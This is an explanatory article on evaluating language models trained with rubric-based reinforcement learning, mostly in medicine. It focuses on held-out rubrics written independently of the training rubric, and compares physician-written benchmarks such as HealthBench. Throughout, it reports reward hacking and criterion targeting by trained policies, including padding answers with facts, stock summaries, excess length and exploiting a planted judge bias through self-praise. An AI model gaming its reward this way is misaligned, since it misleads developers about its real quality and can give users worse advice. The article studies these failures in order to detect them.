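# Grading RL-trained outputs with independently written held-out rubrics

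## Rubric rewards and what it means to hold a rubric out

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on questions that have no single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice or for an account of a research field. In mathematics and programming, software can check the final answer or run a set of tests, and developers reward the model when it passes. These checks don't work for open-ended questions, so developers write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do and avoid, and have a second language model check each answer against it. The points an answer earns become its reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

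A model may learn to collect rubric points while its answers stay the same or get worse. The training score won't show this, because training is designed to raise that score. One check is to grade the same answers with a second rubric that other people wrote and that was not used in training. How much this check can establish depends on what differs between the two gradings.

### From a prompt to an update

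The policy is the model being trained. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight. The training rubric is the one used to compute the reward, and the training judge is the model that checks the policy's outputs against it.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the whole cycle in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They took 20,000 medical prompts and about as many in science, and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. Their policy, the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, was the training judge. In the variant that most later work uses, the judge answers yes or no on each criterion separately, and a weighted sum combines the verdicts into one score.

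Aggregation is the general name for the rule that does this last step. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual rule as

$$R = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A negative weight marks a fault. The denominator is the most an answer could earn, which puts long and short rubrics on the same scale, and the clip turns any negative result into 0.

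Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever, and the rubric has four criteria. One answer gets these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby today | +8 | yes | +8 |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | +4 | no | 0 |
| Advises frequent feeds | +4 | yes | +4 |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | yes | −4 |

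The points sum to 8 and the positive weights sum to 16, so the reward is 8/16, or 0.5. Without the aspirin, the reward would be 12/16, or 0.75.

Research groups handle negative criteria differently. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) credits an answer with the weight of each fault it avoids, then divides the answer's total by the sum of the absolute weights. The answer in the table then scores (8 + 4)/20, or 0.6. Gunjal and colleagues reach the same figure by phrasing the fault positively ("avoids recommending aspirin"). HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, subtracts points for faults. A single conversation can score below zero, and only the average over all conversations is clipped, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). A blank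 answer scores 0 when faults subtract points and 0.2 when avoiding them earns credit, so comparing scores from two rubrics requires computing both the same way.

For training itself the choice hardly matters, because of how the update works. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which came out of DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it judges each answer only against the other answers to the same prompt. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, answer $i$ has the advantage

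$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Say the policy wrote four answers about the baby:

- Answer A is the one in the table, with reward 0.5.
- Answer B explains the thermometer and the feeds and never mentions a doctor. It also earns 0.5.
- Answer C gives the advice about the doctor and the feeds, without aspirin, and earns 0.75.
- Answer D mentions only the feeds and earns 0.25.

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. C has an advantage of +1.41, D has −1.41, and A and B have zero. The update makes the wording of C more likely and that of D less likely, and A and B contribute nothing. Under the rule of Mahmoud and colleagues, the rewards would be 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, and the advantages would be the same. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rubric Dropout* that any fixed divisor cancels in this step. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to every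 reward, so only the clip can change the advantages.

If all answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a study of medical question answering, reports that exact ties rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. In the third pass, 85% of the ties were at full marks, so the rubric could no longer distinguish those answers even if they differed in quality.

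### Why the reward is only a proxy

Answers A and B earn the same reward, although one sends the baby to a doctor but also recommends a dangerous drug, and the other omits the referral. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, meaning that when criterion scores are summed, easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. Each criterion earns a fixed amount however hard it is to meet. A language model can easily add a reminder about feeds, but a sound decision on urgency takes clinical reasoning that the model may not reliably have.

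A rubric is also finite, and anything it omits has no effect on the score. None of the four criteria above would penalize an answer for burying the advice to see a doctor under two pages of general information. The judge also makes mistakes, and weaker judges remain in use because stronger ones cost more. Yang and colleagues put the price of their stronger judge at 20 times that of the training judge, which is affordable for an occasional evaluation but too expensive for grading every answer at every training step.

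In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) model the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and noise. They define reward hacking as training that raises the bias term while true quality stalls or falls. A training log records only the total, so to separate the parts they planted a known bias, adding 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer showed some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight set-ups the policy found the bonus, and the combined reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or dropped. The policy that learned to praise itself on medical prompts ended at 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before any training and 47.4 after training without the planted bias. Because the bonus was so large, these results are weak evidence of how often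 natural biases do this much harm, but they do show that the algorithm can find and exploit a bias.

The observation is older than rubrics. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which are networks that learn from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept going up. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve

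$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the proxy in use. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and past that point further training does harm. Larger proxies, and proxies with more training data, reached better gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same inverted U in methods that use no separate reward model. Yang and colleagues have since reported it for rubric rewards.

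Gao and colleagues could draw their curve because they had decided in advance what would count as the true score. A team training on rubrics has no such gold score and has to find a stand-in, and a second rubric is one candidate.

### New prompts are not a new rubric

The standard precaution in machine learning is to set some examples aside and test on those. This guards against memorisation, because a model that has only memorised the training questions will fail on new ones. With rubric rewards, developers set prompts aside in the same way, and each test prompt has a rubric from the same source as the training rubrics, applied by the same judge.

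Holding out prompts does not test for criterion targeting, which means learning to satisfy rewarded criteria without producing the quality they stand for. Yang and colleagues give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. Rubrics for thousands of prompts include some version of "well-organized", and the summary satisfies it every time, whatever the rest of the answer is like. The rubric for an unseen prompt will include that criterion too, so the summary raises the score there just as it did in training. The scores on held-out prompts are then evidence that the policy has learned something general, but what it has learned is to open with a summary.

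A single trick can satisfy many criteria even when each is specific to a prompt, because the criteria share a form. Many require the answer to mention some fact, so a policy that packs in more facts, including ones nobody needed, will satisfy more of them on any prompt.

Mahmoud and colleagues in effect tested this. They held out about a tenth of their prompts and, every 25 training steps, graded answers to 300 of them in each subject. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores on the held-out prompts rose steeply and were at or near their highest at the end of training, so those scores alone would have given no reason to stop. When a panel of three stronger models graded the same answers against the same criteria, the scores rose much less and soon levelled off.

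*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the training rubric as a single draw from the many rubrics that would be reasonable for a given prompt, and reward hacking as overfitting to that draw. On this view, the held-out rubric should be a second draw. But if the same model writes both rubrics from the same instructions, they will share many quirks.

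A held-out rubric, strictly defined, is a set of criteria written independently of the training rubric and never used to reward, select or tune the policy. The ban on selection is easy to overlook. Gao and colleagues also optimised without training, by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and the gold score again rose and then fell. A team that saves twenty versions of its policy and releases the one with the best held-out score is also optimising by selection, though more weakly, so the score it reports will be somewhat too high.

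### Five things an evaluator can change

Between training and evaluation, an evaluator can change five things.

- New prompts test whether the policy's gains extend past the questions it trained on.
- New criteria test whether the answers are better in respects that training did not reward.
- If other authors write the rubric, the comparison tests whether the gains depend on the tastes and blind spots of whoever wrote the first one, person or model.
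- A different judge, usually a stronger one that serves only for evaluation (a reference judge), tests whether the training judge gave credit that a more careful reading would refuse.
- A different aggregation tests whether the score depends on letting cheap criteria offset a missed important one.

Changing only the judge, the criteria or the aggregation rule lets an evaluator see where a difference comes from. Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the training judge with their panel and kept the answers, criteria and aggregation the same, so any gap had to come from the judging. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has one judge grade the same answers on two sets of criteria, so the gap comes from the criteria. The paper also isolates aggregation by training again with the same wording for every criterion but a new rule that counts a group of criteria only if all of them are met.

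A held-out test is harder when several of its parts change at once, such as the prompts, the criteria, who wrote them and the judge, but whatever stays the same can still hide a problem. Yang and colleagues evaluated their medical policies on new prompts with new criteria written by physicians. The training judge's scores kept rising, and the decline appeared only under the stronger judge. This problem may also affect the original results of Gunjal and colleagues, who report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench over training with a single overall rating as the reward. The policy had not seen the prompts or the physician-written criteria, but the judge was GPT-4o-mini, the same model that had supplied the reward. Some of the gain may be real and some may disappear under a stricter judge, but we can't tell how much from the published figure.

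Another of their experiments suggests that who writes the rubrics may matter less than one would expect. They trained one policy on physicians' rubrics and another on model-written rubrics based on reference answers, then graded both on 1,000 further HealthBench prompts with the physicians' criteria. The policy trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8% and the other scored 35.9%, so having physicians write both the training and test rubrics gave no apparent advantage.

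## Rubrics written by separate authors, and the physician-written sets

Gunjal and colleagues compared average scores, which can stay the same even when a rubric author's habits raise the scores of some kinds of answer and lower others. A second author will probably have different habits, in which case an answer tailored to the first author's rubric loses its advantage.

Hiring different people doesn't by itself make the held-out rubric independent. They may read the training rubric, look at the policy's answers, or start from a draft by the model that wrote the training rubric. Each of these lets the training rubric influence the held-out one. The precautions follow the order of the work, from choosing authors to freezing the finished rubric. The best-documented examples come from clinical benchmarks, whose teams wrote rubrics to compare finished models. These teams had no training rubric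 to hide, so their projects show how to carry out the separate steps but don't test the whole procedure.

### Choosing the authors and limiting what they see

The held-out rubric should be written by people who had no part in the training rubric, so that the training rubric's blind spots don't carry over. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, describe a careful way to staff such a project. Their Med Evidence Bench is a Chinese-language set of 1,536 clinical items, built by fourteen clinicians from seven hospitals. Two advisers set the scope and the rules, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three verifiers checked them against the medical evidence, and two reviewers settled disputes. All of them declared conflicts of interest concerning the models under test, related products and the bodies that write clinical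 guidelines. Physicians with a direct conflict took no part in the final ruling on the affected criterion. A held-out rubric project should also count work on the training rubric as a conflict.

If a model wrote the training rubric, a team might ask a different model to write the second one. That is cheaper, but models learn from much of the same text and may miss the same things. In *ConRub-Med*, three models from different companies each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt, and a fourth model kept only those that all three had proposed. This filter removes individual models' quirks but keeps whatever the three have in common. It worked well for training. Policies trained on the agreed criteria scored 32.7 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 23.6 to 26.0 for policies trained on a single model's criteria. The filter is less suitable for a held-out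 rubric, because a model-written training rubric most likely already includes the criteria that every model proposes. Experts' criteria differ more from model-written ones. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, found only moderate overlap between the two.

It also matters that different people write and check a rubric. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for health assistants that read data from wearable devices. Eight health researchers and engineers and one lead physician developed the criteria from about 4,000 real user queries. A panel of six then tested whether the automatic scores matched expert judgment. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between numerical scores and equals 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.876, compared with 0.291 for an older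 evaluation method.

The paper's main text describes the second panel's six members as separate from the curators, but its appendix calls the two panels only "mostly disjoint". Each panel had one experienced physician, apparently the same person. If so, the second panel had no physician who was new to the criteria. Its other five members were health experts, so the agreement is still some evidence, but it is a weaker clinical check than "separate" suggests.

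The team should not show the rubric authors the training rubric, the policy's outputs, or a draft from the model that generated the training rubric. An author who has seen the training rubric may copy its concerns or deliberately avoid them. An author who has read twenty outputs that open with the same bulleted summary may get annoyed and write a criterion against such summaries, and the resulting drop in the score would partly reflect what the author had been shown. A draft from the model is risky because people who edit a draft tend to keep its structure and most of its items.

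Model outputs can shape a test set even when they don't influence the wording of any criterion. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,500 Chinese clinical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. After these were written, experts graded answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and removed the cases on which the combined score was above 50%. The remaining cases are hard, especially for those three models. A policy trained from a DeepSeek model would therefore get a low score partly because of the filter. Grading the starting model on the same cases reveals most of this effect, since the filter has lowered its score too.

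The judge model should not help write the rubrics either, because it may interpret its own wording more generously than someone else's. Zheng and colleagues used their main judge, GPT-5.1, only after the experts had finished the rubrics. Zhao and colleagues were less strict. The model that graded their answers, gpt-oss-120b, had earlier checked the draft criteria for errors in evidence, units and thresholds, although physicians reviewed every finding and made the decisions.

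### Writing from the prompt and the sources

The people writing the held-out rubric need the prompt and the primary sources, which in medicine are mainly clinical guidelines. Without sources, they write from memory or ask a chatbot, possibly the one that wrote the training rubric. A reference answer is a poor substitute for these sources. Gunjal and colleagues had models base the training rubrics on reference answers, and a second group of authors working from the same answers would inherit the same omissions.

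Zhao and colleagues assembled about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, standards and textbooks, and excluded unvetted material from the open web. They linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to the passage supporting it. The verifiers checked that the passage applied to the patient in the case, including age group, type of test and units. Each criterion had to describe a single behavior, and its wording could not be stronger than the evidence, so a finding that is "suggestive of" a disease could not become "diagnostic of" it. Authors could not score the same claim twice in one item, so one sentence could not earn points repeatedly.

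Working this closely from sources produced criteria that went beyond the prompts. Many required the answer to state the relevant clinical rule and name a source for it, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts requested only an interpretation of the case. The ten models in the study averaged 0.165 on these criteria and 0.366 on criteria that required them to apply the evidence to the patient. An answer could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points for citation. In a held-out rubric, criteria like these would lower a policy's score for leaving out something the user didn't request.

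Rubric authors also have to decide how much to cover. In a pilot, Zheng and colleagues found that short rubrics missed core content and long ones included minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so the team settled on 30 for every case. They gave the rubric authors a bank of 73 general requirements as a reference, which the authors did not have to use in full. The requirements came from earlier metrics, expert interviews and the literature, and included answering the main question early, listing the warning signs that call for urgent care, and not offering "please consult a physician" in place of substance. A few, such as having a mechanism for collecting user feedback, could not apply to a single answer.

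A shared bank reminds different authors of the same basic points, but it also makes their rubrics more alike. About 42% of the 75,000 criteria in ClinConsensus appear in only one case, while others recur across hundreds. Eleven models met the recurring, general criteria on communication, disclaimers and safety compliance 60.2% of the time, and the case-specific clinical criteria 38.8% of the time. The general criteria are also the most likely to be in a training rubric already. A held-out rubric made up mostly of them would be easy to pass and would be a poor test of criterion targeting, so evaluators should report scores for the two kinds separately.

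### Review, pilot and freeze

Next, someone other than its author should check each rubric, so that one person's errors and preferences don't go straight into the score. In ClinConsensus, a physician other than the author reviewed each case, and senior clinicians later audited about a fifth of the cases left after filtering. In the first review, reviewers in the group that wrote about 1,800 of the cases examined 10% to 30% in depth, while those in another group read about 80% in full.

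Zheng and colleagues estimate that the writing takes 8 to 16 physician-hours per case, depending on difficulty, and a review another 2 to 4. Across 2,500 cases, the writing alone comes to nearly 30,000 hours.

Before any scoring, the team should try the criteria on answers from models unrelated to the policy. A pilot exposes criteria that graders read in different ways, and criteria that every answer meets or none does. If the pilot used the policy's own answers, the rubric's writers would end up adjusting it to the policy. Results from the two Chinese benchmarks show the kinds of problems a pilot can catch. On 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines, the ten models Zhao and colleagues tested scored between 0.975 and 0.997, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement. On 160 ClinConsensus cases, none of the eleven models met even 10 of the 30 criteria.

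A pilot can also measure how much a rubric rewards length. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same cases and found that the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. Some of that rise is deserved, because a detailed answer contains more. But policies often write longer answers as training goes on, and if the training and held-out rubrics both reward length, both scores will rise together and comparing them won't reveal the effect of length.

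Answers written by people are also a useful comparison. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases and had other physicians grade the results. The answers met only 34% of the criteria, about 10 of 30. The eleven models averaged between 39.6% and 52.1% on the full set when graded by GPT-5.1, which was stricter than the physicians. Physicians may write briefly and leave out routine points, and a checklist gives no credit for points left out, so a policy can outscore them on a held-out rubric by including more points. The higher scores therefore don't show that the models give better medical advice.

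The team used the physicians' result to set a threshold. An answer earns nothing until it meets 10 criteria, and then earns more for each further one. With $s_i$ for the number of criteria that answer $i$ meets and $n$ for the number of answers, the score is

$$\text{CACS@10} = \frac{100}{21\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\; s_i - 9)$$

An answer that meets 9 criteria contributes 0, one that meets 10 contributes 1/21 of the maximum, and one that meets all 30 contributes the full amount. GPT-5.2 met an average of 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9 on this measure, which is calculated from the same verdicts.

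Evaluators have to fix the aggregation rule in advance along with the criteria, or they could choose the rule after seeing which one gives the result they prefer. Zhao and colleagues froze their items, criteria, weights, grading procedure, aggregation and length adjustment on 1 May 2026, before they evaluated any model. Zheng and colleagues published checksums for the public part of their set, so anyone can confirm that the files haven't changed. But freezing a rubric doesn't stop others from training on it. Any developer can download the public part of Zheng and colleagues' set, which contains all 900 low-difficulty cases with their criteria. The other 1,600 cases are available only on request, for non-commercial research, so they are safer as held-out material.

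### What HealthBench contains

Few teams can pay for tens of thousands of physician-hours, so most use HealthBench instead. According to Zheng and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Models generated most of the conversations. The conversations cover seven themes, including emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty, and asking the user for missing context.

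Each HealthBench criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) gives two examples. An answer earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Both are case-specific criteria, each written by a physician for one conversation. HealthBench also has consensus criteria, which several physicians agreed on and which apply to many conversations. They cover behavior such as referring emergencies and avoiding unsafe advice. Zhang and colleagues chose the consensus criteria for their training experiments because graders disagree about them less. However, a policy is trained on the same ones repeatedly, so it has more chances to learn a formula that satisfies them.

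In the part of HealthBench that Agnoli and colleagues used, which was limited to English-language questions about health problems, 12,218 of the 41,180 criteria (about 30%) describe content to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues instead classified 76.1% of criteria as presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, and 22.5% as absence criteria, which it meets by leaving something out. The two counts can differ because a criterion with negative points can also penalize an omission, and an answer avoids that penalty by including the missing item.

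The balance matters for detecting criterion targeting because only absence criteria can penalize the errors and clutter that a policy adds when it packs in facts. But the author of an absence criterion has to guess which errors answers will contain. Agnoli and colleagues graded the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results and found that HealthBench's physicians had often guessed well. Where a rubric named a specific false or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries contained it. In Med Evidence Bench, the ten models nearly always avoided the listed safety errors, with an average safety score of 0.976, so those criteria can do little to separate good answers from bad ones.

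HealthBench's official judge is GPT-4.1, and its authors tested it against physicians with a statistic called macro-F1. Take the physicians' verdict as correct. For the verdict "met", count the times the judge also said "met" (TP), the times it said "met" wrongly (FP) and the times it missed one (FN). Then

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of this value and the same value computed for "not met". Suppose physicians find 50 criteria met and 50 not met, and the judge agrees on 35 of each. Both F1 values are 70/100, so the macro-F1 is .70. In this balanced case, it equals the share of matching verdicts.

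In a random sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of .707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and .681 among the physicians themselves. GPT-4.1 thus agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. That supports its use, but the standard is low, because graders with a macro-F1 near .7 disagree on many individual verdicts. The physicians' disagreement also limits how closely any judge can match them.

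Macro-F1 can hide a grader's leniency, which doesn't average out over thousands of criteria as random disagreement does. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) measured similar macro-F1 scores for GPT-4.1 (.709) and the open model Qwen3-32B (about .67). But when the two graded Qwen3-32B on HealthBench Hard, GPT-4.1 gave it 0.147 and Qwen3-32B gave itself 0.288.

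The three physician-written sets compare as follows. The last two rows give macro-F1.

| | HealthBench | ClinConsensus | Med Evidence Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 262 physicians | 141 physicians | 14 clinicians |
| Size | 5,000 conversations | 2,500 cases | 1,536 items |
| Criteria | 48,562 | 75,000 | 6,411 |
| Treatment of faults | Subtracts points | No separate penalty | One serious error cancels the item's points |
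| Agreement among physicians | .681 | .706 to .837, depending on the model graded | .904 |
| Agreement of main judge with physicians | .707 | .759 | .930 |

The high agreement in Med Evidence Bench may be partly due to its rule of one behavior per criterion and its links to source passages. The sample may also have contributed, because Zhao and colleagues tested agreement on one model's answers to 159 items based on laboratory reports, while Zheng and colleagues used answers from eleven models. Even in the Chinese laboratory cases, physicians agreed least on arguably the most important judgment, whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the patient.

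### Held out from which training run?

HealthBench is public and well made, so developers also train on it. Its criteria are held out only for policies that were not trained on them, and anyone reading a HealthBench score has to check how the team trained the policy being scored.

Ye and colleagues used the physicians' criteria on 4,000 easier HealthBench conversations as the training rubric, with the policy acting as its own judge. They then tested on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 0.147 to 0.500, above the 0.462 they list for GPT-5. The test prompts and the judge were both new, which makes this stronger evidence than a rising training score. But the same group of physicians had written the criteria for both sets, following the same conventions. The policy's answers also grew until they hit the length limit, and they became less concise, clear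 and readable. The experiment doesn't show whether criteria written by people with other priorities would have recorded the same improvement.

A random split separates training from testing even less. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) randomly assigns 4,000 HealthBench conversations to training and the remaining 1,000 to evaluation. The two sets therefore resemble each other in difficulty, authorship and style, and the evaluation tests only generalization to new prompts.

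The connection can also be indirect. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) wanted a short list of reusable criteria so that developers wouldn't have to write a rubric for every prompt. They used a computer to group HealthBench's criteria for tasks involving health data by similar meaning, then had experts refine the groups into 29 general criteria. One group, for example, joined a criterion about preserving a patient's details with one about not inventing laboratory results, since both require the answer to stay faithful to the record. For each training prompt, a model picked the relevant criteria from the 29, and these determined the reward.

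The team then evaluated its policies with HealthBench's original criteria and presented this as a way to avoid circular evaluation. This avoids grading a policy on the exact list that trained it, but the 29 criteria summarize the physicians' rubrics, so a policy that learns them learns what those physicians tend to ask for. The *Health-SCORE* team also tested on CSEDB, a Chinese set with its own rubric scheme built around safety and effectiveness. For these policies, CSEDB is much closer to a held-out rubric than HealthBench is.

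*ConRub-Med* is a cleaner case. Its training criteria came from the three-model procedure, and the team used HealthBench Hard, whose authors had no part in the rewards, only for evaluation. The policy's score there rose from 6.3 to 39.0. The team also used the last saved version of each policy rather than the best-scoring one. However, the paper compares several versions of its training procedure on HealthBench Hard, and the full method did best. If the team used those scores to decide which version to keep, the final result reflects some selection.

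Zhang and colleagues used different criteria for training and evaluation but took the prompts for both from one subset of HealthBench. They trained small Qwen models with RubricsTree's criteria as the reward, and the smallest model's score rose by 66.7% relative to its starting point. The physicians' criteria supplied no reward, but the models were trained on the same type of conversation they were tested on.

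A team may also start from a model that has already trained on the test set. HealthBench has been public since 2025, so its prompts and criteria may be in newer models' training data, either directly or through synthetic data that other models produced. Grading the model before and after reinforcement learning helps, since any head start affects both scores. This is only a partial remedy, because reinforcement learning may teach the model to make better use of what it memorized.

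The same checks apply outside medicine. Experts have written PRBench for law and finance, ProfBench for the natural sciences, finance and consulting, and ResearchRubrics for long research reports. Contamination is a practical problem in these fields too. Some prompts in ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics, were in a policy's training data, and evaluators had to filter them out. A filter for repeated prompts would not have caught the overlap in *Health-SCORE*, which was in the criteria and could be found only from the training rubric's history.

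## Choosing different criteria and measuring how far two rubrics overlap

Two rubrics can reward the same things even if their authors never saw each other's work. Two physicians asked what an answer about neck pain should contain will probably both list posture advice, stretches and a warning about serious symptoms. A policy that has learned to mention these things will do well on both lists, whether or not its advice is sound. The lists can also overlap in form. If most items on both lists only require a mention, an answer packed with facts will score higher on both.

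People who write a held-out rubric need instructions about what kind of criteria to write. But if the two rubrics differ, a policy could improve by the standards of the training rubric and gain almost nothing on the held-out one. Evaluators need to know how much the rubrics overlap before they interpret a difference between the scores.

### Ways to break quality into criteria

An answer can mention every relevant fact and still reach the wrong decision. The criterion "mentions that numbness can be a warning sign" checks for a fact, while "tells a user with a numb arm to see a doctor promptly" checks a decision. Medical schools face the same problem in practical examinations, where students examine actors playing patients and an examiner ticks off a checklist. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, a study of such examinations in Saudi Arabia, notes that expert-made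 checklists often fail to capture why a student did badly, such as a gap in knowledge or reasoning. Examiners therefore also give an overall rating, which is more open to bias.

Yes-or-no scoring also treats a missing fact and a wrong one alike. *ConRub-Med* instead had its judge give 1 point for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. For example, if there are three criteria, an answer that gets two right and one wrong scores 2/3 under yes-or-no scoring, while an answer that gets one right and omits the other two scores 1/3. Under the three-way rule, both average 1/3. With this rule in training, the policy's score on HealthBench Hard rose from 32.7 to 36.4, but each version was trained only once.

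Rubric writers also choose between presence and absence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues classify constraints on what an answer may contain, and checks that its claims are true, as absence criteria. About three-quarters of HealthBench's criteria are presence criteria, so a held-out rubric with more absence criteria would differ from it in form as well as in content. A rubric can't consist only of absence criteria, because a blank answer would meet them all. Absence criteria are also harder to judge, because the judge has to read the whole answer and check its claims, whereas it can confirm from a single sentence that the answer mentions something.

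Case-specific criteria test content that a policy can't supply with a stock phrase, and graders may also apply them more consistently. In ten of the simulated consultations in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two actors separately played the same patient, and the paper compares the rankings of physicians and two AI systems from the two encounters. Kendall's tau-b, which equals 1 when two rankings match, ranged from 0.545 to 0.915 for the case-specific scores. It varied more for broader ratings, which used the same categories for every patient. But the case-specific scores were sums of points while the broader ones were single ratings, so part of the difference may come from the scale.

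The right mix of common and case-specific criteria depends on the prompt. Zheng and colleagues used a larger share of common criteria for simple cases and a larger share of case-specific ones for complex cases. This is sensible for coverage, but comparing easy and hard cases then also involves comparing different kinds of criteria.

The last choice is how finely to divide a requirement. The standard advice, as in *PRBench* (2025), is that each criterion should test one thing, and that the criteria should together cover a perfect answer without repeating each other. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives a statistical reason for using many small criteria. If a judge's errors on ten equally weighted criteria are independent and have the same variance, their average has a tenth of that variance, though averaging doesn't reduce the judge's leniency.

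Splitting criteria too finely causes a different problem. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) argue in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that criteria should be the smallest units that still mean something, because smaller ones can reward answers that look right but are confidently wrong. For example, if a child's painkiller dose depends on weight and the rubric splits this into "names the drug", "states a dose" and "refers to the child's weight", an answer with a dangerous dose can meet all three criteria. Zhao and colleagues merged criteria when one caused or included another, and otherwise divided them until a physician could judge each one separately. If the training rubric is finely split, larger held-out criteria can test whether the pieces together form usable advice.

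### One question, two rubrics

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces a HealthBench question that shows how much these choices matter. The user has neck pain from leaning over a phone, is fairly sure it isn't an emergency, and wants to fix their posture. The upper half of the table below lists three of the physicians' criteria, slightly shortened. One carries −5 points but penalizes an omission, so it counts as a presence criterion. The lower half is an invented rubric that checks decisions.

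The first of two invented answers is long and gives a dozen tips, including texting less, calling instead and, near the end, holding the phone at eye level. It also suggests twisting the neck sharply until it cracks, and says to mention any numbness, or worsening headaches, tingling or weakness, at the next routine check-up. The second, shorter answer starts with holding the phone at eye level, adds one gentle stretch, and says to see a doctor promptly if any of those symptoms appears.

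| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inclusion rubric** | | | |
| Gives direct instructions for relieving the strain and improving posture | +9 | yes | yes |
| Suggests less texting and more calls | +6 | yes | no |
| Does not advise professional help if symptoms worsen or numbness develops | −5 | no | no |
| **Score** | | **15/15 = 1** | **9/15 = 0.6** |
| **Decision rubric** | | | |
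| Puts holding the phone at eye level before other advice | +6 | no | yes |
| Says to see a doctor promptly about new numbness or worsening weakness | +8 | no | yes |
| Recommends twisting the neck forcefully | −8 | yes | no |
| **Score** | | **−8/14, clipped to 0** | **14/14 = 1** |

The long answer gets full marks on the inclusion rubric and zero on the decision rubric, and the two rubrics rank the answers in opposite orders. The judge graded correctly, because "Bring it up at your next check-up" is advice to seek professional help, though poor advice, and the inclusion rubric has no criterion about timing. If a new author had written three more inclusion criteria, such as "suggests voice messages", the long answer would probably have scored well again.

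Rubrics that people and models wrote for the same request also produce such reversals. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Annotators wrote a short rubric for each request without seeing the answers. One user wanted Java code to convert every possible SQL query into the format of the MongoDB database. The annotators' rubric required the answer to admit that covering every case is unrealistic and to define what the code would support. A model-written rubric required particular software libraries and design patterns. An answer that claimed to handle everything passed the model's rubric and failed the annotators', while an honest answer with a limited scope did the reverse.

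*RubricBench* kept the judge fixed and changed only the rubric. DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the answer people preferred in 57.8% of pairs with its own rubrics and in 84.9% with the annotators' rubrics. The gain was 22 to 28 percentage points across seven judge models. On 100 of the pairs, people were also less accurate with model-written rubrics, at 61% with Gemini's and 92% with the annotators'.

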